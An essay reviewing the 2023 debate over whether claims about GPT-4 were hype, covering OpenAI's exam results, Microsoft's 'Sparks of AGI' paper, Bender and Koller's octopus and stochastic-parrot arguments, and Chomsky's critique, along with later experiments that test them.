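# The skeptics' 2023 case that claims about GPT-4 were hype

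## GPT-4's release and what its critics objected to

GPT-4 is a language model that OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released in March 2023. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Later that month, researchers at Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, published a long paper presenting GPT-4 as an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly a machine with the breadth of human ability. Some cognitive scientists, linguists and computer scientists responded that this was hype. They did not all mean the same thing by the word, so it is hard to say who turned out to be right without considering their objections separately.

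### How these systems work

A language model reads and predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute and one of the critics, uses the unfinished sentence "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…" as an example. The model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability. "Deserved" and "expected" should get high probabilities, and "grapes" and "apocalypse" very low ones.

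Suppose the actual next word is "deserved" and the model gave it a probability of 0.2. Developers usually measure the error, called the loss, as the negative logarithm of that probability, which here is about 1.6. The loss would have been about 0.7 if the model had given the word a probability of 0.5. A separate training program calculates how much each of the model's parameters (the strengths of the connections in its neural network) contributed to the error, and adjusts them all slightly to make "deserved" more likely. Developers repeat this over an enormous number of web pages, books and transcripts in a stage called pretraining. To produce text, the system picks a likely token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

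Grammar alone is enough to rule out "grapes", but preferring "deserved" to "sneezed" requires either some grasp of how grades work or a good enough statistical record of how people write about grades. Much of the dispute over GPT-4 is about which of these the model relies on.

A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives, which makes it an awkward assistant. Developers therefore post-train it by paying people to compare several responses and choose the best, then training the model further towards the kind of response people chose. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that post-training greatly improved GPT-4's score on a test of resisting common falsehoods but worsened its calibration. The probability GPT-4 gave to an answer generally matched how often such answers were right before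 post-training, but the match was much worse afterwards. Post-training made no difference on average to its scores on multiple-choice exam questions, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam ability came mainly from pretraining.

That finding counts against the view that next-token prediction could not produce such scores. But OpenAI had also built GPT-4 to accept images and trained it on human ratings, so it was not a pure language model. Arguments about what a system trained on text alone can never do need some adjustment before they apply to it. Mitchell similarly describes today's chatbots as complex software systems that are more than language models.

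Reasoning models came later, with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. The developer uses reinforcement learning to train the model to write out long working before it answers, which GPT-4 in 2023 was not trained to do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), such systems have become mainstream since January 2025, do substantially better on hard mathematics, coding and science, and improve further with more computing time per answer. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) uses "reasoning model" as the name of a product feature, with no claim about whether the system truly thinks, which seems sensible. A reasoning model's success on some task in 2025 is therefore poor evidence that a critic misjudged GPT-4, though it may be very good evidence against a forecast the same critic made.

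### What OpenAI and Microsoft claimed

OpenAI's headline claim was that GPT-4 showed "human-level performance on various professional and academic benchmarks". Its staff gave GPT-4 exams written for people, without training it specifically for those exams, and estimated what percentile of human test takers each score matched. The table below includes GPT-3.5, the earlier model that powered ChatGPT.

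| Exam | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 298 of 400 (about 90th percentile) | 213 of 400 (about 10th) |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 163 (about 88th) | 149 (about 40th) |
| GRE Verbal (graduate admission) | 169 of 170 (about 99th) | 154 of 170 (about 63rd) |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 (8th to 22nd) | 2 of 5 (8th to 22nd) |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | rating 392 (below 5th) | rating 260 (below 5th) |

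The report's abstract includes the bar exam result but not the results in the bottom two rows. The bar figure is also open to doubt. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) cites a reanalysis by Martinez that put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of July test takers.

Besides exam results, OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, shortly after training began. It did this by fitting the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to much smaller models, where C is the computing power used in training, b is negative, so that loss falls as C grows, and c is the loss that would remain however much computing power was used. The small models had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and the prediction was very accurate. This is strong evidence that pretraining on a larger scale reliably makes a model better at predicting text, but much weaker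 evidence about what else the model will be able to do. OpenAI did forecast GPT-4's pass rate on part of a set of programming problems, but conceded that some abilities remained hard to predict.

In the report, OpenAI also acknowledged GPT-4's faults. The model still hallucinated, producing fluent but false statements. It made simple reasoning errors, could be confidently wrong, and did not learn from experience. OpenAI withheld the model's size and the make-up of its training data.

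The Microsoft paper, "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", went further. Its lead author, Sébastien Bubeck, and his colleagues had used an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI was still developing. Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023) reports their central claim, that GPT-4 was "a significant step towards AGI", and their definition of AGI as systems with broad intellectual capabilities, including reasoning, planning and learning from experience, at or above human level. Their caveats got less attention than the title. As The Decoder reported, they called GPT-4's patterns of intelligence "decidedly not human-like" and denied that it came close to doing everything a human can do.

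The researchers tested GPT-4 mostly by trying things, and a New York Times article reprinted by Khaleej Times describes several of the trials. They asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and GPT-4 proposed laying the eggs in three rows on the book with the laptop on top. They asked for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes. They also asked it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams with code. They then deleted the code for the horn and asked GPT-4 to put the horn back, which it did.

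Bubeck had a better reason for working this way than the critics generally allowed. In Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), an interview from the month of the release, he said that nobody at Microsoft knew exactly what OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on, so any published benchmark might be in the training data. He therefore asked for things that nobody would have put online. He was sure that no TikZ unicorn existed on the internet. If so, GPT-4 could not have copied one and must have relied on something like a concept of a unicorn, with a head, a horn and legs in the right places.

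The inference is reasonable, but it depends on his being right about the internet, and GPT-4 could still have seen code for horses and horns separately. In trials of this kind, the experimenter also decides whether an answer is impressive only after seeing it. The paper did offer more than anecdotes, though. *GPTEval* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a survey of early tests of ChatGPT and GPT-4, notes that Bubeck's team also measured how well GPT-4 detected personal information in text. It scored 77.4%, against 40.8% for the best earlier system.

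Bubeck was just as open about what GPT-4 could not do. In his favourite demonstration, GPT-4 had to change one digit in a short arithmetic equation to reach a different result. A person would try digits until one worked, but GPT-4 named one immediately and was usually wrong. The wrong answer then became part of the text from which it predicted the next token, and it went on to justify the mistake. GPT-4 also kept no memory between sessions, was hard to teach new concepts, and could not prove theorems that people had not already proved.

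These admissions sit awkwardly with the paper's own definition of AGI, which includes planning and learning from experience. GPT-4 was poor at planning and did not learn from experience. The paper's claim holds only if "step towards" and "sparks" are taken to mean something short of meeting that definition.

### The critics

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, argued that GPT-4 had not solved the old problems of truthfulness and reliability, and that larger models of the same kind would not either. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, called language models an off-ramp on the road to human-level AI. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who studies automated planning, argued that language models cannot plan by themselves and that their apparent reasoning is closer to approximate retrieval.

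Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. In 2021, she and her co-authors had coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" for such systems. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that these programs could learn languages impossible for humans as easily as real ones, and so explain nothing about human language. Mitchell was, and largely still is, concerned that tests built for people rely on assumptions that fail for machines. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton who wrote the newsletter AI Snake Oil, thought the exam scores were weak evidence of how GPT-4 would perform in professional work.

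Several of these positions predate GPT-4. Chomsky's best-known essay on the subject was about ChatGPT and appeared about a week before GPT-4's release. LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning had written in 2022 that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". This may explain why GPT-4's scores did so little to change these critics' minds.

### Four charges under one word

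One charge was that OpenAI and Microsoft had misdescribed the system by using words such as "intelligence" and "understanding" that did not fit it. Bender argued that the description was false, while Marcus, writing the day after Microsoft's paper came out, complained that it was too vague to be false. He asked whether a calculator might also count as an early yet incomplete AGI.

Others said the evidence was weak. In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that GPT-4's training data might have included the test questions. They added, following Bender, that exams for people lack construct validity when a machine takes them, meaning that they no longer measure what they are supposed to. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, made a similar complaint about the Microsoft paper in a Wired article excerpted in the Siebel School's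 *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023). Ringer said the paper "shows some interesting phenomena" and then makes over-the-top claims. Outside tests did not settle the matter. Mao and colleagues describe a university computer science exam on which GPT-4 scored 24 points out of 40, just above the student average of 23.9. ChatGPT also passed, but the examiners, Bordt and von Luxburg, warned against taking its pass as a sign of comprehension, because so much of the material was online.

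Marcus also objected that the scientific community could not test Microsoft's core claim without access to the training data. Outsiders did not have the same model either, since Microsoft had tested an early version that it described as more powerful than the public one.

The critics' remaining objection was that the method would not lead much further. Marcus's *GPT-4's successes, and GPT-4's failures* described the improvement over GPT-3.5 as only quantitative, with the same limits as before. This was not a fringe opinion, and it lasted. Fortune (2025) reported a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which over three-quarters of respondents thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI.

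The charge has held up fairly well if "the method" means ever larger pretraining runs, because developers themselves moved much of their effort elsewhere. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that OpenAI used less computing power to pretrain GPT-5, released in August 2025, than it had for GPT-4.5. The charge is much weaker if "the method" means anything with a language model at its core, since that includes reasoning models. Bubeck had conceded part of the narrower version in 2023. He thought next-word prediction might be good enough for training, but that producing text one token at a time was "very limiting" and that a system able to plan and revisit mistakes would need something slightly different.

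None of the four charges implies the others. OpenAI could have published every detail of GPT-4 and still have been wrong to say it reasoned. The exam scores could have been sound even if the method stalled the next year. A model that only predicts text and understands nothing might still keep getting more useful for a decade.

The critics also did not treat the four objections as a single position. Narayanan and Kapoor argued forcefully about evidence and secrecy, but in the same article they called GPT-4 "genuinely exciting" and expected it to relieve professionals of tedious work. Marcus came closest to holding all four objections, yet his first response opened with "GPT-4 is amazing, and GPT-4 is a failure." Nearly three years later, in *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, he described himself as modestly bullish on AGI, though not by way of language models. LeCun was running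 AI research at a company that built its own language models, and he objected to the idea that scaling them up would be enough.

The charges also call for different answers. Better exams would help answer the charge of weak evidence, disclosure would help answer the charge of secrecy, and the forecast could be checked over time. None of these would answer Bender's version of the first charge, because if training on form gives no access to meaning, no score, however good the test, could show that GPT-4 understood the questions.

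## The stochastic parrot argument: can text alone teach meaning?

Bender argued three years before GPT-4 that training on form alone cannot teach meaning. She made the case in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), a 2020 paper written with Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University. The leading models then were Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2, both tiny by the standards of 2023, but Bender and Koller presented the problem as a limit in principle. If they were right, no amount of added text and computing power would have given OpenAI a model that understood any of that text.

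### The argument of 2020

Bender and Koller define form as anything people can observe of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or movements of the mouth or hands. They define meaning as the relation between form and something outside language. They write it as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is the communicative intent a speaker uses e to convey. Understanding means recovering i from e. If someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns a real window in a place the speaker and listener share, and a listener who understands knows which window it is and what to do to it.

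They also define a relation C ⊆ E × S that pairs each expression with its conventional meaning s, which stays the same whoever uses the expression. A listener combines s with the situation to guess at i. On their account, conventional meaning also connects language to things outside it, because there has to be some way of testing that meaning for truth against a model of the world.

The argument then runs as follows.

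1. To learn what a language means is to learn M or C, and both connect expressions to things outside language.
2. A language model, which they define as a system trained only to predict strings, learns only from form.
3. Form alone does not contain enough signal to learn M or C.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning, however much text its developers give it.

The skeptics can define meaning as they choose, and a pure language model by definition learns only from form. Their argument therefore depends almost entirely on whether text contains too little signal to teach meaning.

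Bender and Koller's argument resembles the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room of 1980, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. Searle assumed that the answers were perfect but still denied that the man understood them. Bender and Koller thought a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, because it could not connect its words to the world. Their argument is riskier than Searle's but more useful, because it implies that such models will be unable to do some things.

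### The octopus

Their main illustration is a story about two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. He knows no English and cannot see the islands, but he is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time he can predict B's replies accurately. Then he gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

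Small talk goes well, because it only has to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions and asks for suggestions. O has never seen a coconut or a rope, so he replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to write when A talked about ropes and nails. A may well accept this, but only because she supplies all the meaning herself. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O has no idea what she means. Bender and Koller write that he would fail the test here if the bear had not eaten A before she noticed.

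Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 for help with a bear attack and printed its first five answers. One answer was to punch the bear with a stick and then run to the store. They thought GPT-2 had learned which words go with bears and sticks, but not what any of them meant.

The thought experiment was a fair enough picture of GPT-2, but it has an obvious problem as a picture of GPT-4, because O has read only the messages of two castaways. GPT-4's training text presumably included encyclopaedias, engineering manuals and advice about bears. Bender and Koller insist that the amount of form is irrelevant, but the kind of text surely affects whether O could help with a catapult. Any current chatbot gives sensible answers to both of A's requests. The catapult and the bear were therefore poor examples of tasks that only a system with access to meaning could do, though this does not prove that chatbots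 understand.

Bender and Koller also make the argument with the programming language Java instead of an octopus. Meaning is easier to define here, as the function from a program's inputs to its outputs. Suppose a developer trains a model on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but never shows it a program running, and then asks it to work out what a program will output. Their point was that this test is absurdly unfair, because the training data leaves out what the model would need.

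Colleagues objected that code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what a function should return for a given input. Bender and Koller granted this, but replied that the developer would first have to equip the learner to recognise and interpret such tests. That seems wrong. Next-token prediction requires a model to predict the "49" in a line stating that square(7) must equal 49, which is already practice at working out what the function does and needs no special equipment. Gu and colleagues later ran much the same experiment in Python, with 800 short functions, in a benchmark called CRUXEval (2024). Code Llama 34B, a model that Meta had trained to predict text and code, gave the right output 46% of the time. GPT-4 scored 81% when it wrote out its working. A score of 46% is well short of mastery of Python, but far too high for a model with no means of learning what programs do.

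### The 2021 passage

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) introduced the parrot metaphor a year later. The paper is mostly about the energy that large models use, their cost, and training sets so big that nobody can document them or correct their biases. It relies on the 2020 argument for its claim that language models do not understand language.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the paper that coined the phrase, argues that a language model's text is not grounded in an intention to communicate, a model of the world, or a model of the reader's state of mind. Readers find the text coherent, the paper argues, because people habitually look for intentions behind language. It concludes that a language model is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on probabilities of how they combine,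 "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means involving chance).

The 2020 argument concerned what a system can learn from text. The 2021 passage also describes how the system produces text, and "stitching together sequences" suggests that it works with pieces it has seen before. The denial that there is any model of the world behind the text is a claim about the system's internal workings, which researchers have since examined to test it.

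Even sympathetic readers do not defend every clause. In *🎯🦜*, a line-by-line reading of the passage, Salvaggio (2026) defends the passage's reason for its denials, that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. To the objection that web text consists largely of people sharing thoughts with readers, he answers that the data preserve the words but not the intent behind them. He finds the denial about the reader's state of mind hardest to defend, because companies use human ratings to fit a model's text to an imagined reader.

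### How much of the world is in the text

Bender and Koller accept that text carries some information about the world. They say that what the octopus learns reflects what A and B meant, and that BERT had probably learned "a potentially useful, but incomplete, reflection of the actual meaning". People write that coconuts float because coconuts do float, so patterns in text are partly patterns in the world. The dispute is over how much of the world a learner can recover from them. Since this looks like a question of degree, the claim that a system trained only on text has "no way to learn" meaning is a strong one.

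One argument for this view is that people constantly have new things to say, so an octopus without access to meaning would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. This assumes that a system that doesn't know what words refer to must store every reply, when it could also generalise. A neural network with a fixed number of parameters can reply correctly to messages that nobody has sent before, and the dispute is about whether it does so by grasping meaning.

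They also argue that children do not learn a language by passive exposure. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German. In another study, infants learning English learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds after brief contact with a live speaker, but not after hearing Mandarin on television or radio. Television has pictures as well as speech, though, so some of these children had more than form and still did not learn. The studies strongly support the claim that children need interaction, but they are poor evidence about a neural network trained on more words than any child could hear.

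Bender and Koller's thought experiment about photographs is a better test of the premise. A developer trains a model on English text and, separately, on a huge collection of unlabelled photographs, with nothing connecting them. The developer then shows the model a photograph and asks how many dogs are jumping. Bender and Koller thought the model would have no way to answer. Its ability to answer depends partly on how closely the structure of text matches the structure of images.

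Text models and vision models both represent what they learn as lists of numbers, called embeddings, which can be treated as positions in a space. A text model places "cat" near "dog" and far from "lorry", and a vision model arranges pictures of these things in a similar way. If the two arrangements have nearly the same shape, a researcher can rotate one to fit the other, so that the word "cat" ends up near the pictures of cats. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews experiments in which such mappings retrieved visual concepts from text embeddings, and treats the results as evidence against the octopus argument.

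These results are evidence that text alone teaches a model a good deal about how visible things resemble and differ from each other. But researchers usually work out the mapping from some known pairs of words and pictures, which the thought experiment rules out. Matching the two structures without such pairs is harder, because a structure may fit the world in more than one way. More detailed text leaves fewer false matches, so this too looks like a matter of degree.

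Bender and Koller anticipated this kind of problem. Researchers had already built translation systems from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated sentences to link them. Bender and Koller conceded that if those systems ever became as accurate as systems trained on translations, that would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding. The same reply is available whenever a model passes a test. Anyone who gives it every time has abandoned the prediction that models trained on form will fail, and is left with Searle's position.

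### Reference and the relations between concepts

Philosophers have also attacked the argument by asking whether a speaker needs any contact with a thing to refer to it. Hilary Putnam admitted in the 1970s that he could not tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because he belonged to a community in which some people could tell, and he used the word as they did. Matthew Mandelkern, a philosopher, and Tal Linzen, a computational linguist, apply this to language models in "Do Language Models' Words Refer?" (2024). They argue that the strings in a training set are more than shapes because their history leads back to people who named and used things. If that history is enough for Putnam, it may be enough for a model, and the octopus's failure to recognise a coconut would not stop his word "coconut" from referring to coconuts.

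A defender of the octopus argument can answer that Putnam intended to use "elm" as other people did, and that a photocopier also produces words with a history, but nobody thinks it refers to anything. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether a language model counts as a member of the community, and it is not clear what would settle that. Reference of this kind also requires little knowledge, since Putnam could refer to elms while knowing almost nothing about them. Mandelkern and Linzen confined their claim to reference, and they may be right about it without having shown that a model understands much.

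Steven Piantadosi, a cognitive scientist, and Felix Hill, a researcher at DeepMind, reject the argument's definition of meaning. In "Meaning without reference in large language models" (2022), they argue that a concept gets its meaning largely from its relations to other concepts. This is plausible for a word like "Wednesday", which has no object to point at and makes sense only through its place among the other days. If meaning is like this, text is a good place to learn it. They add that researchers can't tell from a model's training objective whether it has such concepts, and have to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

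Bender and Koller had already rejected defining meaning as a system of relations among expressions. They wrote that such a system is only a sort of deep syntax, and that calling it meaning ignores the purpose of language, which is to convey intents. This is a disagreement about the word "meaning", so no experiment will settle it. The philosopher Diego Marconi drew a more useful distinction between two abilities that people with full command of a word normally have together. One is knowing that coconuts are fruit, grow on palms and have hard shells. The other is being able to pick out a coconut. The octopus argument is fairly convincing about the second ability but much less so about the first, which covers most of what people ask of a chatbot.

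### "Three plus five equals"

In an appendix, Bender and Koller made one prediction that anyone could check. They treated arithmetic as something outside language that a reader has to connect words to. They then asked GPT-2 to continue "Three plus five equals". None of its five continuations was correct. Four gave seven, six, ten and five, and one gave no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

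"Climbing towards NLU", presented in July 2020, argued that simple arithmetic was beyond any pure language model. GPT-3, a pure language model that OpenAI had described in late May, had already shown otherwise. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reported that GPT-3, given some worked examples in its prompt, got every two-digit addition in the test right and about 80% of three-digit additions. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the three-digit problems and found fewer than 1% of them, so simple recall does not explain the score. GPT-3 got only about a quarter of four-digit additions right, which suggests that it had not fully learned the method children learn at school. Systems built on language models now do research mathematics, but they have had post-training and often use tools, so GPT-3 remains the fairer test of a claim about pure language models.

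It would be unfair to judge the whole argument by one remark in an appendix. But Bender and Koller were applying their own theory, and there are only a couple of ways to explain the mistake. Arithmetic may not be outside language, because its rules show up in how people write sums, or it may be outside, and a model can learn something about an outside world from text. Either way, the theory was a bad guide to which tasks a model trained on text would fail.

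### GPT-4 did not learn from text alone

Bender and Koller limited their argument to systems trained only to predict strings. They wrote that it did not apply to a model trained further on reading-comprehension questions, because the marked answers contain information beyond form. They thought that adding photographs or records of successful dialogue was an exciting line of research, and that a model might learn meaning from such data to the extent that the data captured what people intended.

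GPT-4 took image input and was trained on human ratings, so the argument as written does not cover it. A rating is weak evidence of intent, since it records only that someone preferred one reply to another, but it does give the model some information about whether a reply was what the person wanted. Anyone who used the 2020 argument against GPT-4 in 2023 therefore needed the further premise that the images and ratings added too little to matter. OpenAI's finding about pretraining and exam scores gives that premise some support, but the support is awkward because the finding also implies that most of the scores came from text prediction.

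Reasoning models differ even more from the models the argument originally targeted. During their training, a program often runs the code a model has written and rewards the model if the output is correct. Under Bender and Koller's definition, a program's meaning is what it does with its inputs, so this training gives the model evidence about meaning as well as form. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues on different grounds that the parrot is no longer a good metaphor for these models, because they learn to reason by imitating and then refining what successful reasoners do. It also calls the result a form of human-level reasoning, which is a much bigger claim and does not follow from the failure of the metaphor.

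### What people mean by the phrase

By 2023 "stochastic parrot" had become a slogan, and people used it for several claims that have little to do with one another.

| Claim | What would count against it | How it stands |
|---|---|---|
| The model strings words together from counts of which word follows which | Correct answers that such counts do not favour | False of GPT-3 and its successors |
| Its words have no connection to things | An account of reference that needs no contact, or success at picking things out | Open for pure language models, weak for models trained on images |
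| Nothing inside it amounts to reasoning | Depends on whether reasoning means a kind of process or a kind of result | Hard to maintain on the second reading, open on the first |
| Its skills collapse on unfamiliar problems | Good results on problems with altered surface or rules | Partly true in 2023, and an empirical matter since |
| It cannot revise what it believes | Use of new information given in a conversation | False within a conversation, true of most models' parameters after training |
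| It cannot take responsibility for what it writes | Nothing a model could do alone, since people assign responsibility | Untouched by technical progress |

A critic whose claim in the first row is refuted can switch to the one in the last row without appearing to change position. Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake when they refute the claim in the first row and declare the whole argument refuted. Salvaggio, for example, uses "stochastic parrot" to mean roughly a system that writes fluently without informed intention or accountability, and GPT-3's arithmetic is irrelevant to that claim.

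Two of the 2021 paper's authors tried to clarify the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2026. Bender had already discussed it as a metaphor in *Unsafe AI for Education* (2025), a journal interview. In a May 2026 Medium post, "Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions", she stated that the phrase is a description, not a hypothesis. This fits her wider concern with how people talk about AI. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that even "artificial intelligence" does not name a coherent set of technologies. The clarification also fits the authors' politics, since they responded to the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training stronger models by asking for transparency and accountability instead.

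A description can still be false. GPT-3 was "trained to predict strings of text", but that implies nothing about what it can do. Saying that it produces text "haphazardly" and "without any reference to meaning" does have such implications, and evidence about how models work can count against it. If Bender means only to describe the training, "stochastic parrot" is accurate but much less interesting than its reputation suggests.

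The other author was Margaret Mitchell, who signed the 2021 paper as Shmargaret Shmitchell and is a different person from Melanie Mitchell. Her post, "No, AI is not a stochastic parrot", separates language models from the AI systems that companies build around them, and applies the phrase only to the models. She explains that a model parrots smaller spans of text, according to how probable they are as a continuation, rather than playing back text verbatim. She writes that the phrase was meant to name an error in logic, in which people associate fluent language with intelligence and so conclude that a fluent machine is intelligent.

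People do mistake fluent text for evidence of understanding, and the warning against this was a good one in 2021, when fluency was most of what language models offered. It is also the best part of the octopus story, in which A reads meaning into the octopus's replies. But the warning is advice about weighing evidence and cannot establish that a model lacks understanding. It also has less force when a model writes a program that runs or gets a sum right, because those results do not depend on a reader's interpretation.

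### An experiment with invented languages

In September 2026, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues at the University of Vermont tested a version of the claim that makes predictions. Their paper, *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, defines the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis as the view that surface patterns, such as which symbols tend to occur together, ultimately explain everything a model does. They then looked for tasks in which those patterns would lead a model to the wrong answer.

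The researchers described the rules of invented languages in plain English, without examples, and asked models to write in those languages. They tested GPT-4o (OpenAI's 2024 successor to GPT-4), OLMo, Llama and Qwen, running Qwen both with and without its reasoning mode. Each set-up produced 50 outputs for each of seven rules. The researchers also searched eight large training corpora for 19 strings from their prompts and answers, and found only one of the strings, in unrelated contexts.

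One group of tasks tested whether models merely echo odd material in a prompt. The researchers asked for an ordinary English story, then for an English story with a list of rare letter pairs in the prompt, and then for a story in a new language built from those pairs. The median share of rare pairs in GPT-4o's stories was zero without the list, 0.2% when the list was present but the story was in English, and 57% when the prompt said to use the pairs. The same list had very different effects depending on the instructions, which is hard to explain by co-occurrence alone. In another task, models had to add an irrelevant second verb to each verb in a story. When the prompt specified that the two verbs should be unrelated in meaning, the verb pairs became less similar in every model.

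The hardest tasks were translations between invented languages. In one, the ending -qw marked the past tense in the first language and the future in the second, which was one of about 15 rules. Every model came closer to the correct answer than random strings did, but a model could do this partly by repeating letter combinations from the prompt that also appear in the answers. The other translation task prevented this by using numbers and punctuation for answers that shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a match, Qwen with reasoning had a median similarity of 0.65 to the correct answer and sometimes matched it exactly. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored zero.

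Zimmerman and colleagues call their result an existence proof. Some models sometimes follow the content of an instruction even when familiar patterns favor a different response, and that is enough to refute a hypothesis about everything models do. The researchers do not claim that the models understand as people do. It is doubtful that Bender ever held the strong hypothesis in the form they tested, and they say they are testing what people often take "stochastic parrot" to imply.

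The experiment bears much less on Bender and Koller's 2020 argument. The instructions, the invented languages and the answers are all text, so a model could do every task perfectly without connecting any word to a thing. Their argument applies most directly to base models, which have had pretraining and no further training. Llama, the only base model in the study, gave the weakest results. In the story task, there was no statistically significant difference between its use of the rare letter pairs when told to write in the new language and when the pairs were merely in the prompt.

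## The linguists' argument from grammar and explanation

Noam Chomsky has argued for more than sixty years that children are born with much of the structure of language, because they hear too little speech to work out a grammar from scratch. Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) applied this view to chatbots in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*. Chomsky and Ian Roberts are linguists, and Jeffrey Watumull was director of artificial intelligence at a technology company. The New York Times published their essay on 8 March 2023, six days before OpenAI released GPT-4.

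The essay was mainly about ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, but people later used it against GPT-4. Its wording encouraged this by describing what "ChatGPT and similar programs" lack by design. It also named Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, which Microsoft said the following week had been running on GPT-4 all along.

Bender and Koller had asked whether a system can learn what words refer to from text alone. Chomsky and his colleagues object to the way machine learning systems learn, so their objection would apply even to a system with a camera and a robot arm. They claim that these systems predict without explaining, learn impossible languages as easily as real ones, and will misread certain English sentences. Their essay separately criticizes ChatGPT's moral evasiveness.

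### The falling apple

Chomsky and colleagues hold that true intelligence requires explanation, including a grasp of what could not happen, and that machine learning offers only description and prediction. For example, "the apple falls" is a description, and "the apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds that any such object would fall, and that the apple would not have fallen but for gravity. Chomsky and colleagues conclude that programs like ChatGPT lack true intelligence and will always make "superficial and dubious" predictions.

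The doubtful premise is the one about machine learning. It fairly describes pretraining, in which only the accuracy of predictions counts. But a model might become good at prediction by representing causes, and experiments on causal and physical knowledge can test whether models do this.

Chomsky and colleagues also complain that machine learning systems can learn both that the earth is flat and that it is round. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025), a paper otherwise critical of language models, calls this kind of point true but trivial, because people can learn impossible ideas too.

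The apple example is a poor test because thousands of textbooks already explain that the apple would not have fallen without gravity, and any chatbot can write the same. Asking for an explanation of something new would be more informative. English grammar is one possible subject, since the essay states that these programs "cannot explain the rules of English syntax".

Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes (2023), in *Large linguistic models*, a paper they later extended to newer systems, asked models to do the work of a linguist. They wrote 90 new sentences and 30 sets of invented words, so that no model could have seen the answers. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and three graduate students in linguistics marked the results. One sentence was "Eliza wanted her cast out", which can mean that Eliza wanted somebody to throw a woman out or that she wanted a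 medical cast removed. All four models recognised that the sentence was ambiguous, but this is weak evidence, because every sentence in that task was ambiguous and a model that always said yes would have got full marks. The models also had to draw a tree diagram of the grammar behind each reading. Only o1 got the diagrams for Eliza's sentence broadly right, and GPT-4's were too confused to interpret. Overall, o1 was far ahead on tree diagrams and on working out sound patterns in the invented words, though it still made many mistakes.

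So Chomsky and colleagues were roughly right about GPT-4's ability to explain syntax, but their broader claim about what machine learning programs cannot do held for about eighteen months. They could fairly reply that o1 was applying a theory of grammar that linguists had invented and that was probably in its training data. Beguš and colleagues leave open whether a model could come up with a new theory.

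### Impossible languages

One premise of the argument about impossible languages is that an innate universal grammar limits the languages people can learn. The other is that programs like ChatGPT have no such limits and learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". If both are true, these programs do not learn language as people do. A typical impossible language has rules that depend on counting words. Its speakers might negate a sentence by putting "not" after the third word, whatever that word was. Real languages instead have rules about phrases and clauses, which can be any length.

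Direct evidence about people is scarce, because nobody can ethically raise a child on an impossible language. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (Chemla and Nefdt, 2024) describes an experiment from the 1990s with Christopher, a man with an extraordinary gift for languages. Researchers taught him Berber and Epun, an invented language with impossible rules. Neither Christopher nor the comparison group could learn the rules that ignored sentence structure.

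The evidence about machines was also thin in 2023. The essay linked its phrase about equal facility to a single experiment, which Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers published in 2020. They used recurrent neural networks, an older design than the transformers behind ChatGPT.

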